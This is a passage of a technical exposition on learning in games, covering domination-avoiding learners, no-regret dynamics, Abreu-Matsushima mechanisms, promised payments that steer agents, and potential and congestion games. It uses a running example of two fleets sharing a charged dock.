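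At the charged dock, fleets that start at (0, 0) and best-respond to the last round both move to 1/3, then 1/9, then 7/27. These are the ends of the intervals in the table. The fleets also converge if they take turns or respond to traffic counts a few rounds old. Jaggard and colleagues found orders of moves that can prevent convergence, but these require at least two stable outcomes, and the charged dock has one.

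However, the definition is strict about what agents eventually do, and much standard software never quite meets it. For example, multiplicative weights always gives every action at least a small probability. For such software, we can only ask how often it plays an eliminated action.

### Domination-avoiding agents

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, answer that question for a very broad class of learners. They call an action a *δ-empirically dominated* up to round t if a single alternative a′ earned more than a in all but at most δt of the t rounds. A learning algorithm is *domination-avoiding* if, against any adversary and for every ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that in any long enough run it plays δ-empirically dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds, on average.

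The theorem covers any finite game in which every agent is domination-avoiding. In such a game, the share of rounds in which an agent plays an action removable by iterated elimination goes to zero. This elimination removes an action only if a single other action strictly dominates it, so actions dominated only by a random mixture of actions remain.

The proof concerns lasting actions, those that agents keep playing in a non-vanishing share of rounds. Suppose a lasting action a does worse than a′ against every combination of the rivals' lasting actions. The rivals play other combinations only in a vanishing share of rounds, so a matches or beats a′ only in a vanishing share of rounds. Then a becomes δ-dominated for every δ, and a domination-avoiding agent must almost stop playing it, which contradicts the assumption that a is lasting. So for each alternative, a lasting action must do at least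 as well against some combination of the rivals' lasting actions, and no action removed by repeated elimination meets this condition.

The theorem requires a finite list of actions, so suppose the dock takes bookings in steps of 0.05. Elimination then leaves three levels, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25, because 0.15 and 0.25 are best responses to each other. The total booked is then at most 0.5. A finer grid also leaves 0.2 and one level on either side. Nisan and Zerah get a similar result for two sellers who compete on price for customers with varied tastes, where prices end up within two grid steps of the competitive price.

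Nisan and Zerah prove that the class includes these learners:

| Learner | Why it avoids dominated actions |
|---|---|
| Fictitious play, which best-responds to the rivals' past frequencies | An action that almost always did worse is not a best response to those frequencies |
| Mean-based learners, including multiplicative weights at a fixed rate | The action's total payoff falls far behind |
| Multiplicative weights with a learning rate that declines over time | Early rounds count for more, but a small enough share of exceptions cannot outweigh the rest |
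| Internal-regret minimisers | Replacing the action with the better one wherever it occurred would have paid |
| Versions of any of these that run a separate copy for each of finitely many contexts | Each frequently used copy avoids the action |

The calculation for mean-based learners shows how such proofs go. Scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let c be the smallest nonzero difference between two payoffs. Over t rounds a δ-dominated action loses at least c in (1 − δ)t of them and gains at most 1 in the rest, so it trails by at least

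t·(c − δ(c + 1)).

With δ = c/(2(c + 1)), the gap is at least ct/2 and grows in proportion to time, so a mean-based learner almost stops playing the action. Extending the class beyond mean-based learners matters in practice because software that runs indefinitely usually lowers its learning rate, which makes multiplicative weights no longer mean-based.

Q-learning, a common method that also values the future rounds an action leads to, falls outside the class.

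The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and each stage of elimination has to wait until the previous one is nearly complete. It also requires every agent to be domination-avoiding. If only fleet 1 is, it still stops sending traffic much above 1/3, but fleet 2 may send 1, and their total then exceeds the dock's limit. An operator who could choose the fleets' software might prefer the algorithm in *Uncoupled Bandit Learning towards Rationalizability* (2021), which guarantees that in any finite game, play itself, not just average play, converges to actions that survive elimination.

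### No-regret play of dominated actions

The table omits ordinary no-regret learners because they can keep playing actions that elimination removes. Suppose the fleets at the charged dock repeat a 121-round schedule, playing (0.4, 0) sixty times, (0, 0.4) sixty times and (1, 1) once. A fleet that has the dock to itself earns 0.16 by sending 0.4, and each fleet loses 2.5 when both send 1, so each earns 60 × 0.16 − 2.5 = 7.1 over the schedule. The best fixed action against the rival's traffic is a little below 0.2 and would have earned about 6.94, so neither fleet has any regret. Yet elimination removes every action in the schedule, and total traffic reaches 2 once every 121 rounds.

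The fleets can do this because they gain more from taking turns than the little they lose by sending 0.4 where 1/3 would have been better, and a fleet that always sent 1/3 would give up that gain. A domination-avoiding agent compares the two actions round by round, so it would find that 1/3 beat 0.4 every time and would stop sending 0.4. The mistake also shows up as *internal regret*, which measures how much an agent would have gained by switching from one action to another in only the rounds where it played the first.

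Play can be even worse in linear congestion games, where agents share resources whose cost rises in proportion to use. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove that in some of these games, no-regret algorithms converge to a coarse correlated equilibrium at the fast rate of 1/T while every agent plays a strictly dominated action in every round. This extends the general point, familiar from Flokas and colleagues, that coarse correlated equilibria allow dominated actions, which the paper credits to Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2013). Nisan and Zerah likewise show that no-regret sellers can sustain arbitrarily high prices in their pricing game.

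Both results prove that some no-regret learners are bad. Piliouras and colleagues choose their algorithms adversarially to make play follow a fixed cycle, and no vendor would sell a fleet such software. Nisan and Zerah ran multiplicative weights and another standard no-regret algorithm for a million rounds, and both reached the competitive price. An operator should therefore ask which algorithm a fleet runs.

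### Rules that react only to current payoffs

Dominated actions can also survive when agents follow rules of thumb. In *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010) study large populations whose members occasionally switch strategy. For every switching rule that meets four conditions, they construct a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points. The conditions are that behaviour changes continuously with payoffs, growth rates correlate positively with payoffs away from equilibrium, the population stops changing only at Nash equilibria, and an unused best response begins to spread.

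The idea is clearest in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, so the population cycles forever under many of these rules. Hofbauer and Sandholm add a "feeble twin" of scissors, which always earns slightly less than scissors. Whenever paper is common, both scissors and its twin do well, and agents who switch to any action with a higher payoff than their current one take up both. For two well-known families of rules, the twin's share of the population exceeds one sixth infinitely often.

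These agents are not domination-avoiding, because they respond to present payoffs and keep no record of the twin doing worse than scissors in every round. The twin also survives only while play never settles, since even these rules lead agents to the best strategy once payoffs stop changing. And the game is not dominance-solvable, because removing the twin leaves rock, paper and scissors, none of which is dominated. So neither this result nor Nisan and Zerah's theorem establishes whether such agents would succeed at the charged dock.

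Some evolutionary rules do eliminate dominated strategies, including the replicator dynamic, which is the continuous-time counterpart of multiplicative weights. Hofbauer and Sandholm find this result fragile, because the rule meets the four conditions if agents who normally imitate others sometimes choose a new strategy directly. However, *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) shows that agents who reinforce actions by accumulated payoff abandon dominated strategies at any level of noise in the payoffs.

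### The Abreu-Matsushima mechanism

In theory, an operator can reach nearly any outcome through elimination. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, prove that with three or more agents, and under very weak conditions, a finite mechanism can *virtually* implement any rule that assigns outcomes to preferences. Virtual implementation means that elimination leaves a single result, a lottery that gives the intended outcome with probability as close to 1 as the operator likes.

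The agents must know one another's preferences. Kunimoto and Serrano (2010) point out that if they don't, the rule must also be incentive compatible, meaning roughly that each agent does best by being honest when the others are honest. It must also meet a condition limiting which differences in private information it can act on.

The method splits one decision into many small ones and fines whoever first departs from the plan. Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, tested it on a two-player game. Each player earns 480 points if both choose red, 240 if both choose blue, and nothing if they differ. The designer wants both to choose blue. Each player submits a sequence of, say, eight choices, each worth an eighth of the original payoffs. The player whose first red comes earliest in the sequence pays 90 points, or both pay if they tie.

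Starting with red is strictly dominated. If the other player also starts with red, changing the first choice to blue loses 60 points but avoids the fine of 90. If the other player starts with blue, the change gains 30 points and at worst leaves the fine in place. Once both players start with blue, the same argument applies to the second choice, and after eight rounds of elimination only the all-blue sequence remains, so neither player pays the fine. With enough choices, the designer can make the fine as small as they like.

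The number of choices is also the first objection. Healy and Mathevet point out that the messages agents must send grow without limit as the mechanism becomes more precise. They also cite a finding by Cabrales that adaptive agents can drift away from the equilibrium because other actions are equally good responses to it. This second objection cannot apply to a finite game in which strict elimination leaves a single combination of actions, because an action that tied for best against that combination would never be strictly dominated and would also have survived. Drift is a concern for mechanisms that rely on weak dominance, such as the one Abreu and Matsushima (1994) use in *Exact Implementation* to obtain the intended outcome with certainty.

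Before anyone had run the experiment, economists disagreed about whether people would follow the argument through so many steps. Sefton and Yavaş had 90 students play 14 paid rounds, each time against a new opponent. Depending on their group, students made 4, 8 or 12 choices per round. Theory predicts all blue with 8 or 12 choices and makes no unique prediction with 4. In the last seven rounds of the two longer games, only about one sequence in thirty was all blue, but in the final round of the shortest game, 29 of 30 sequences were all blue. Students in every group typically chose blue about four times, and those in the longer games then switched to red, as if they had carried out four steps of elimination and stopped.

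Blue was an awkward outcome to aim for, since both players earned more from red. In a second experiment, with another 90 students, blue was better for both players but riskier. All-blue sequences made up 38% of play with 12 choices, but with 8 choices they had disappeared by the final round.

*Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction* (Katok, Sefton and Yavas, 2002), a follow-up that used ten choices, suggests that people do learn, but slowly. None of 43 games produced the predicted outcome in the first paid round, and 30% did in the last. About 95% of the sequences were undominated at the first step, so the students understood the fine and failed only at the later steps. Katok and colleagues also mention an experiment in which a mechanism of this kind worked better when the same two people met repeatedly, as neighbouring fleets would.

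Domination-avoiding software would eventually play all blue here, because each sequence that elimination removes is strictly dominated by some other single sequence. But even ten choices give 1,024 sequences, and the theorem doesn't limit how long the software may take to discard the dominated ones.

A designer can instead look for mechanisms that need fewer rounds of elimination. Arya, Glover and Young (1995), in *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms*, find conditions under which two rounds are enough and the set of messages stays small however precise the mechanism is. Most people may be able to carry out two rounds. Katok and colleagues cite experiments in which people mostly played the equilibrium when reaching it took one or two rounds, but did so much less often when it took three.

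## Promised payments that make a chosen action dominant

The quadratic charge settles the fleets at the dock, but the operator needs the authority to collect it. Suppose instead that the fleets' contracts fix the tariff and let each fleet send any traffic from 0 to 1. The operator can still observe the traffic and promise payments that depend on it. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study a party in this position. It cannot change the rules, forbid actions or make anyone pay, and can influence people only by making promises they believe. They prove that such a party can make each player's action in any chosen pure Nash equilibrium dominant, and that it pays nothing when everyone complies.

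### The price of a target

Let U_i(x) be agent i's payoff from the joint action x, and let V_i(x) ≥ 0 be the payment promised to agent i if x occurs. The promises *k-implement* a set of joint actions if, in the game with payoffs U_i + V_i, every combination of undominated actions lies in the set and the payments at each such combination total at most k. Promises for other joint actions can be arbitrarily large without adding to k.

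For a single target z, Monderer and Tennenholtz show that the lowest possible k is

k(z) = Σ_i max over x_i of [U_i(x_i, z_−i) − U_i(z)],

which is the sum of what each agent could gain by leaving the target alone. The proof constructs the promises. Pay agent i only if it plays its target action z_i. If the others play x_−i, pay it whatever it gives up by not playing its best response to x_−i. Then z_i is a best response to everything the others might do. A little extra money, promised only where the others miss the target, breaks enough ties to make z_i weakly dominant. When everyone complies, agent i receives exactly its gain from leaving z, and no cheaper promise would keep it there. At a Nash equilibrium nobody gains by leaving, so the price is zero, and at any other joint action the price is positive. The result covers finite games and also games like the dock, where actions form a closed,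 bounded range and payoffs are continuous.

If a target is not an equilibrium, the operator has to pay every round to maintain it. With the quadratic charge, both fleets sent 0.2 and the operator collected 0.08. With promises alone, the operator has to pay each fleet 0.08 to keep it at 0.2, because the fleet could earn 0.18 instead of 0.10 by switching to its best response of 0.6. The same traffic then costs the operator 0.16 per round.

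### The dock with target (1, 0)

The joint action (1, 0) is an equilibrium of the uncharged dock, so the price of implementing it is zero. Under one set of promises that implements it, fleet 1 receives 2·x1·x2, which exactly offsets its loss from the delays fleet 2's traffic causes. Fleet 1 then earns x1 − ½x1² whatever fleet 2 does, so sending 1 is strictly dominant.

The operator promises to pay fleet 2 only if it sends nothing while x1 is below ½. The payment is ½(1 − 2·x1)², which is what fleet 2 would have earned from its best response, plus a small bonus b. When x1 is ½ or more, fleet 2 needs no promise because sending anything loses money. With this promise in place, sending nothing is strictly dominant for fleet 2.

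| Traffic (x1, x2) | Owed to fleet 1 | Owed to fleet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | ½ + b |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 2/9 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |

If best-responding fleets start at (0, 0), the operator pays ½ + b in that round. The fleets then move to (1, 0), and the operator pays nothing more.

The operator can drop the promise to fleet 1, which is the larger of the two. Once fleet 2 sends nothing, fleet 1 does best to send 1 even without a promised payment. The game is therefore still dominance-solvable, in two steps, and the most the operator can owe in a round falls from 2 to ½ + b. No-regret learners can fail at repeated elimination, but they succeed here because sending nothing is fleet 2's single best action in every round. A no-regret fleet 2 therefore sends almost nothing on average in the long run, and fleet 1 then has regret unless it mostly sends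 close to 1.

Fleet 2's promise also limits how often traffic exceeds 1.2, whatever fleet 1 does. In any round where the total is above 1.2, fleet 2 earns at least 0.08 less than it would have earned by sending nothing. If its total regret after 10,000 rounds is 100, traffic can have exceeded 1.2 in at most 1,250 of them. A cap is still needed if a single overload is dangerous, but the promise doesn't restrict what the fleets may send. The target also maximizes the fleets' combined earnings at the dock, although all of the money goes to fleet 1.

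The dock's proof holds whichever safe outcome occurs, so an operator might prefer to implement a set of outcomes. Suitable promises are much harder to compute for a set than for a single outcome. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, prove that the problem for sets is NP-hard even with two players and a budget of zero, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. Monderer and Tennenholtz had earlier claimed that the general problem was NP-hard, but other researchers found an error in their proof. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing which wanted action should dominate each unwanted one, a choice that doesn't arise with a single target.

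### Steering no-regret learners

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) adds a small reward for compliance because learning software can get stuck on ties. A mediator watches a game for T rounds, knowing the game and a bound on the players' regret but nothing else about how the players learn. The mediator wants play to approach a chosen pure equilibrium while its average payment per round goes to zero.

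With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mediator pays a player who complies α if everyone else complied too, and 1 + α if somebody didn't. Complying is then always better by at least α, so, as in the randomised auctions, a player with average regret r can deviate in at most a share r/α of the rounds. The average payment is therefore of order α + r/α, where α rewards compliance and r/α compensates for other players' deviations. A smaller α reduces the rewards but lets players deviate more often, and the best compromise is an α of about √r. For standard algorithms, r shrinks as T^(−1/2) over T rounds, so both the average payment and the share of rounds with a deviation shrink as T^(−1/4).

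The bound falls slowly, and halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. For two players whose regret is √T, the theorem bounds the average payment by 0.57 after 10,000 rounds and by 0.057 after 100 million, on a scale where the whole game is worth at most 1. At the dock, the average payment can fall faster because (1, 0) is a strict equilibrium, so the operator need not reward compliance once both fleets comply. If the fleets choose traffic in steps of 0.05 and b is at least 0.00125, a fleet loses at least 0.00125 each time it departs from the equilibrium. The number of departures then grows no faster than regret, and the average payment falls as T^(−1/2), though with a large constant.

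The total payment still grows without limit in these bounds, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget can work against every no-regret learner. In their example, a game has two equilibria and the players start at the wrong one. To move them, the mediator must offer enough that their current position is no longer an equilibrium. The players can respond by playing something that earns them more than ½ in payments, then return to the wrong equilibrium. This adds to their total regret, but their average regret still goes to zero. A budget of B runs out after at most 2B such episodes, and the players stay at the wrong equilibrium. These players are a worst case, and the best-responding fleets above needed only one payment.

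### When the operator sees only the path of play

At the dock, each fleet makes one choice per round and the operator sees both choices. In games with several stages, a mediator may see only the moves players actually made, not what they would have done at points that play never reached. Zhang and colleagues show that promised payments can then fail, whatever fixed limit is set on the payment per round.

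The example is a version of the stag hunt, in which n players do best if all choose stag, but each can choose hare for a safe reward. Usually one randomly chosen player moves alone and earns ½ for hare and nothing for stag. Occasionally all the players move in cyclic order from a random starting player, and each earns 1 if all choose stag. The round stops as soon as anyone chooses hare, so the mediator never learns what the remaining players would have done.

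If everyone is choosing hare, the mediator could pay players for choosing stag alone, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched. The only other time a payment helps is when a player moves first in the group, chooses stag, and sees the next player choose hare. This happens about 1/n as often as moving alone, so the payment must be about n/2 to outweigh the reward for hare. Any fixed limit on payments is therefore too low for a game with enough players.

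Zhang and colleagues avoid this by letting the maximum payment grow as T^(1/8), where T is the number of rounds. A player who complies receives this large payment if someone else did not comply, and a small one if everyone did. Compliance is no longer dominant in every round, but play still approaches the target at the rate T^(−1/4). The average payment falls only as T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

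### Mixed targets, advice and signals

Payments alone also fail when the target requires agents to randomise. Zhang and colleagues use a game in which two players each earn 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and the mediator wants the equilibrium where both toss fair coins. In each round, the players can play a pure equilibrium of the game with payments included, if one exists. If they match, they miss the target, and if they mismatch, the mediator must be paying each of them at least 2. If no pure equilibrium exists, they randomise, and the mediator must have promised large payments at some of the outcomes they randomise over. Players who behave this way never have any regret, yet the mediator cannot get the right mixture from them while keeping payments small.

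The mediator can solve the problem by drawing the joint action itself and privately recommending to each player its part. "Follow the recommendation" is then a single pure strategy, so the earlier results apply to it. At the dock, the operator could toss a coin each round to decide which fleet to tell to send 1, and tell the other to send nothing. Each fleet would average ¼, and obeying would be a best response to a rival who obeys. Monderer and Tennenholtz reach a similar result. They also mention that a system administrator who can read the users' programs could pay users according to the randomisation itself.

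*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) shows that an operator with useful private information cannot always steer players by releasing it selectively instead of paying them. Two players decide whether to invest without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. The mediator knows, and sends a public signal. Suppose joint investment earns each player 2 in good conditions and loses each 3 in bad ones, the two conditions are equally likely, and staying out earns 0. If both players invest every round, each loses ½ per round on average. Signals can change what players believe in a particular round, but they can't change that average, so a mediator who wants both to invest every time must pay each no-regret player at least ½ per round indefinitely.

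Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, signals fail even when combined with payments that vanish on average. This agrees with the price formula, because the target is not an equilibrium. Signals sent before play begins can still speed up convergence by a constant factor, because they give learners a better starting point.

### When the operator does not know the payoffs

An operator with only a rough idea of the payoffs can often promise more than necessary, since it pays nothing extra once everyone complies. The rule that pays 1 + α relies only on the range of the payoffs and the fact that the target is an equilibrium. The equilibrium condition is harder to do without. Suppose delays cost fleet 2 c·x1·x2, and the operator believes that c is 2 when it is actually lower. If c is below 1, fleet 2's best response to a rival sending 1 is to send 1 − c, and the promise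 doesn't prevent this because it pays nothing when x1 is 1. Total traffic is then 2 − c, which exceeds the limit if c is below 0.8. Monderer and Tennenholtz find that when agents have private information, zero-cost implementation is impossible in general, although it works in some VCG auctions.

In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026), the mediator learns the agents' payoffs by making offers. To find out how far an action falls short of an agent's best response, the mediator offers the agent a sum for playing it and counts how often the agent does. If the agent plays the action in at least three quarters of the rounds, the offer was roughly enough. If the agent plays it in at most one quarter, the offer was too low. Repeating this with new offers narrows the range in which the shortfall could lie. Meanwhile, the mediator pays every other agent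 2 per round to keep its action fixed, which is more than any of them could gain by switching.

The mediator needs on the order of Mn³/ε² rounds to learn all payoff differences to within ε, where n is the number of agents and M is the number of joint actions. For two fleets with 21 traffic levels each and ε = 0.05, that is about 1.4 million rounds before constant factors. The method also tests every joint action, so the dock operator would have to pay both fleets to send 1, causing the overload it is trying to prevent. To avoid this, the operator would have to run the tests in a simulation, or skip the unsafe combinations and promise payments generous enough to allow for the payoffs it hasn't measured.

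The full algorithm mixes such tests with steering, and the tests become rarer over time. About T^(3/4) of the first T rounds are tests, which is 10% of 10,000 rounds and 1% of 100 million. Up to logarithmic factors, the gap between actual play and recommended behaviour shrinks as T^(−1/4), as does any shortfall from the mediator's best equilibrium. Average payments fall as T^(−1/8). The equilibria are correlated equilibria, which players reach by following the mediator's advice, and the rates hold even if the mediator sees only the path of play. In simulations of a two-player stag hunt, the players began to follow recommendations almost at once, and the algorithm spent most of the remaining time improving the recommendations.

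The assumption about the learners is stronger than ordinary no regret. The mediator labels each test and the steering phase as separate contexts, and every agent must keep a separate learning state for each label and have no regret within each. A fleet's software would have to accept the operator's labels and start learning afresh whenever a new label appeared. Yorulmaz and Başar list relaxing this assumption as an open problem.

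Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study agents who jointly influence a changing state, such as a pollution level, and whose costs are quadratic, in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*. Each season, a planner announces payments, observes the agents' behaviour with some noise, and updates its estimate of their preferences. It adds small random changes to the payments to see how the agents react, and shrinks these changes over time. If they shrink at the best rate, the average excess social cost over H seasons falls roughly as H^(−1/(2n+1)) and the average net payment as H^(−1/(4n+2)), where n is the number of state variables.

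The planner must know how actions change the state, and it may tax as well as subsidise. The method also assumes that the agents play the Nash equilibrium exactly in every season. It is therefore useful for choosing among equilibria that agents are known to reach, but an operator who needs to prove that the fleets settle can't assume that they do.

### Whether the agents believe the promise

All of these designs require the operator to observe who did what. If the dock's counter recorded only total traffic, the operator could not distinguish (0.3, 0), where it owes fleet 2 money, from (0, 0.3), where it owes nothing. The operator would have the same problem if a fleet could send trucks under its rival's name.

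This kind of promise is harder to make credible than an ordinary contract, because a promise that succeeds leaves no record of payment. If the fleets have always played (1, 0), the operator has never paid them. Software that reads the terms and calculates what each action would have earned can still take the promise into account. Software that learns only from money received has to try the promised action when payment would be due, and if the operator defaults then, it learns that the promise is worthless.

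The operator must also be able to pay. For the full set of promises at the dock, a reserve of 2 covers any single round, and the smaller set needs only ½ + b. The operator could deposit the money with a third party, which would also make the promises easier to believe. But one round's reserve does not cover a long period of learning, and no fixed reserve covers every no-regret learner. In relying on the reserve, the operator also assumes that the fleets do not pay each other. If they did, they could both stay away, collect ½ + b from the operator every round, and share it.

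## Potential games and how fast agents may adapt

At the uncharged dock, best-responding fleets settle if they take turns but can alternate forever if they move together. One function of the two traffic levels explains both outcomes:

Φ(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − ½x1² − ½x2² − 2·x1·x2.

If fleet 1 changes its traffic while fleet 2 keeps its own fixed, Φ changes by the same amount as fleet 1's payoff, because the terms of Φ that contain x1 are the terms of that payoff. The same holds for fleet 2. So when a fleet improves its payoff by moving alone, it also raises Φ. From (0, 0), either fleet alone would raise Φ from 0 to ½ by sending 1, but if both send 1 at once, Φ falls to −1.

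Such a function is a *potential*, and a game that has one is a *potential game*. If an operator can give the interface game a potential, each fleet raises that same function whenever it gains by changing its own behaviour. The operator then has to consider how many peaks the function has and whether fleets will overshoot them.

### Definitions and a test

In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined potentials of several strengths. Φ is an *exact potential* if

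u_i(x_i′, x_−i) − u_i(x_i, x_−i) = Φ(x_i′, x_−i) − Φ(x_i, x_−i)

for every agent i, every two of its actions x_i and x_i′, and every combination x_−i of the others' actions. With a *weighted potential*, agent i's gain equals the change in Φ times a positive number w_i, which may differ between agents. With an *ordinal potential* only the signs must agree, so a move raises Φ exactly when it benefits the agent who makes it.

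The weaker versions matter when the fleets differ. Suppose delays reduce fleet 1's payoff by the usual 2·x1·x2 but fleet 2's by only ½·x1·x2. The game then has no exact potential, but if we divide fleet 1's payoff by 2 and fleet 2's by ½, both contain the same interaction term, x1·x2, so the game has a weighted potential. If a fleet's software maximises an increasing but curved function of profit, the changes in its payoff and in the potential still have the same sign, so the game still has an ordinal potential.

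Monderer and Shapley also showed that four-step cycles are enough to test for an exact potential. In each cycle, one agent switches actions, then another does, then the first switches back, then the second. The game has an exact potential if and only if the movers' gains sum to zero around every such cycle. At the dock, the gains around the cycle from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) are ½, −1½, 1½ and −½, which sum to zero. In matching pennies with stakes of 1, the losing player gains 2 by switching, and four such switches return the players to where they began, so the sum is 8 and no potential exists. For smooth payoffs, it is enough to check that each agent's action changes the slope of the other's payoff at the same rate. At the dock that rate is −2 for both.

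In a finite game with potential Φ, if agents make improving moves one at a time, play must eventually stop, and it can stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium. Each improving move raises Φ, so play never returns to a joint action it has left, and there are only finitely many joint actions. This argument requires only an ordinal potential, and it holds for any order of moves and any improving move, not just the best one.

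With continuous traffic, fleets could keep moving forever for smaller and smaller gains. But Φ always lies between −1 and ½ at the dock, so fleets that move only for a gain of at least 0.01 make at most 150 moves in total.

### Congestion games

Robert Rosenthal described the model case in 1973. In a *congestion game*, each agent chooses a set of resources, such as the roads along a route, and the cost of using a resource depends only on how many agents use it. The potential is

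Φ = Σ_e [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … + c_e(ℓ_e)],

where ℓ_e is the number of agents on resource e and c_e(j) is the cost to each user when there are j of them. An agent who joins a resource as its ℓ-th user adds the term c_e(ℓ), which is exactly the cost it now bears. Since these are costs, improving moves lower Φ.

Suppose four trucks choose between a north gate, where each waits one minute per truck present, and a south gate, where each waits two minutes per truck present. If all four go north, each waits 4 minutes and Φ is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. If one truck switches to the south gate, its wait falls by 2 minutes, and Φ also falls by 2, to 8. No truck can now shorten its wait by switching, because the trucks at the north gate wait 3 minutes and the truck at the south gate waits 2, and any of them would wait 4 minutes at the other gate.

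Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) point out in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* that congestion games and potential games are mathematically equivalent, so the example is more general than it looks.

### Charging each agent for the harm it causes

An operator can create a potential through its choice of charges. Let W(x) be the total value the agents produce, and suppose the charges leave agent i with W(x) − h_i(x_−i), where h_i can be any function of the others' actions. Agent i can't influence h_i, so when it changes its action, its payoff changes by exactly as much as W, which makes W an exact potential. If h_i is the value the others would produce in agent i's absence, agent i receives its *marginal contribution*. At the dock, each fleet's traffic reduces the value the other produces by 2·x1·x2, so the operator charges each fleet that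 amount. As in VCG, each fleet pays for the harm it causes, but the fleets choose their own actions instead of submitting reports, and the operator only has to know the harm.

Sandholm's *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* applies this to a road network whose planner doesn't know how much each driver wants to travel and can see only how many drivers are on each street. Such a planner may be unable to rely on dominant strategies. If all drivers value the trip equally, a route that is best for one driver whatever the others do is best for every driver, so dominant strategies can never spread the drivers over two routes.

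Sandholm's planner instead charges each driver a toll of u·c′(u), where u is the traffic on the driver's street and c(u) is the delay there. The toll equals the total delay that one more driver adds for those already on the street. Suppose one unit of traffic splits between a narrow street with delay u and a wide one with delay ½ + ½u. Without tolls, two thirds of the drivers take the narrow street and everyone's delay is 2/3. With tolls, drivers settle into an even split, the tolls settle at ½ on the narrow street and ¼ on the wide one, and the average delay falls to 0.625.

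Sandholm's guarantee covers any very large population that adjusts continuously, as long as routes with higher payoffs tend to gain users and adjustment stops only at equilibrium. The replicator dynamic does not qualify, because under it an unused route never attracts anyone, but Sandholm proves a version of the result for populations that begin with some drivers on every route. If the delay functions satisfy u·c″(u) > −2c′(u), meaning they don't flatten out too quickly, every population in this class ends up at the efficient pattern from any starting point. Otherwise, the efficient pattern is still locally stable, but other patterns may be too.

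The toll on each street depends only on that street's current traffic, so the planner can set it without forecasting demand. Once traffic has settled, the planner can freeze the tolls, and drivers will return to the efficient pattern after a disturbance.

### Sharing costs by the Shapley rule

Sometimes the operator has to divide a bill among users. Suppose running a crane costs 6 for fleet 1 alone, 4 for fleet 2 alone and 8 for both. Under the *Shapley value*, each user pays the cost it adds on arrival, averaged over all the orders in which the users could arrive. Fleet 1 adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so it pays 5. Fleet 2 adds 4 or 2, so it pays 3. The two shares cover the bill. Charging the fleets their marginal contributions, 4 and 2, would leave the operator 2 short.

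Both rules produce an exact potential, but the potentials differ. With marginal contributions, the potential is the total cost. With Shapley shares, it is 6 or 4 when one fleet uses the crane and 9 when both do. When both use it, their shares are 9 − 4 = 5 and 9 − 6 = 3, which add up to the total cost of 8. Fleets that lower this potential do not necessarily lower the total cost. Shapley shares are also harder to compute, because the number of groups to consider doubles with each extra user, while computing a marginal contribution requires comparing only two groups.

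In *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing*, Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) study which sharing rules guarantee a pure Nash equilibrium. In their model, each agent chooses a set of resources, each resource generates a cost or revenue that depends on who uses it, and a fixed rule divides that amount among its users. The designer knows the cost functions but not which resources will exist or which ones each agent can choose. They prove that a rule guarantees a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that could arise if and only if it is equivalent to a generalised weighted Shapley value. Such a rule may give agents different weights and priorities, and the total it hands out may differ from the true cost or revenue. All of these rules produce weighted potential games or a slight variation on them, so a designer who wants this guarantee has to use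 a rule that gives the game a potential.

The proof constructs a game with no pure equilibrium for each rule outside the family. It shows, for example, that an agent that adds nothing to any group must receive nothing, and that two agents who contribute together to several groups must divide the proceeds in the same proportion each time. Equal division fails when users differ in what they add, but works when costs depend only on the number of users, because it then matches the Shapley value.

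The theorem concerns rules that must work in every game that could arise from the given cost functions. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that other rules can succeed in narrower settings, such as when each agent picks a single resource, and they leave open how rich the agents' choices must be for the theorem to apply. The theorem therefore matters most to an operator who writes one tariff for many sites and unknown customers. The operator of a single dock knows its game and can use any rule that works there.

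### A potential with several peaks

Charging for harm makes the best outcome a peak of the potential, but the potential may have other peaks. When each fleet at the dock pays 2·x1·x2, its best response to the other fleet's traffic x_j is 1 − 4·x_j, or zero if that is negative. The equilibria are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.2, 0.2). The total value W is ½ at the first two and 0.2 at the third.

The symmetric equilibrium is a saddle of W, which falls if both fleets send more or both send less, but rises if one sends more and the other less. Fleets that take turns adjusting will leave the equilibrium after the slightest disturbance and end at (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both outcomes are stable and safe, but the charge doesn't determine which fleet gets the dock. The charge also doesn't help fleets that best-respond at the same time, which still alternate between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

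In Sandholm's road model, efficiency has a single peak because drivers on a street delay one another equally, so spreading out saves time. At the dock, a fleet is slowed less by its own trucks than by its rival's, so efficiency has two peaks, one where the first fleet gets the whole dock and one where the second does.

### Concave potentials

The operator can remove the extra peaks by charging for traffic itself. A charge of ½k·x_i² on the original game changes the potential to

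Φ = x1 + x2 − ½(1 + k)(x1² + x2²) − 2·x1·x2.

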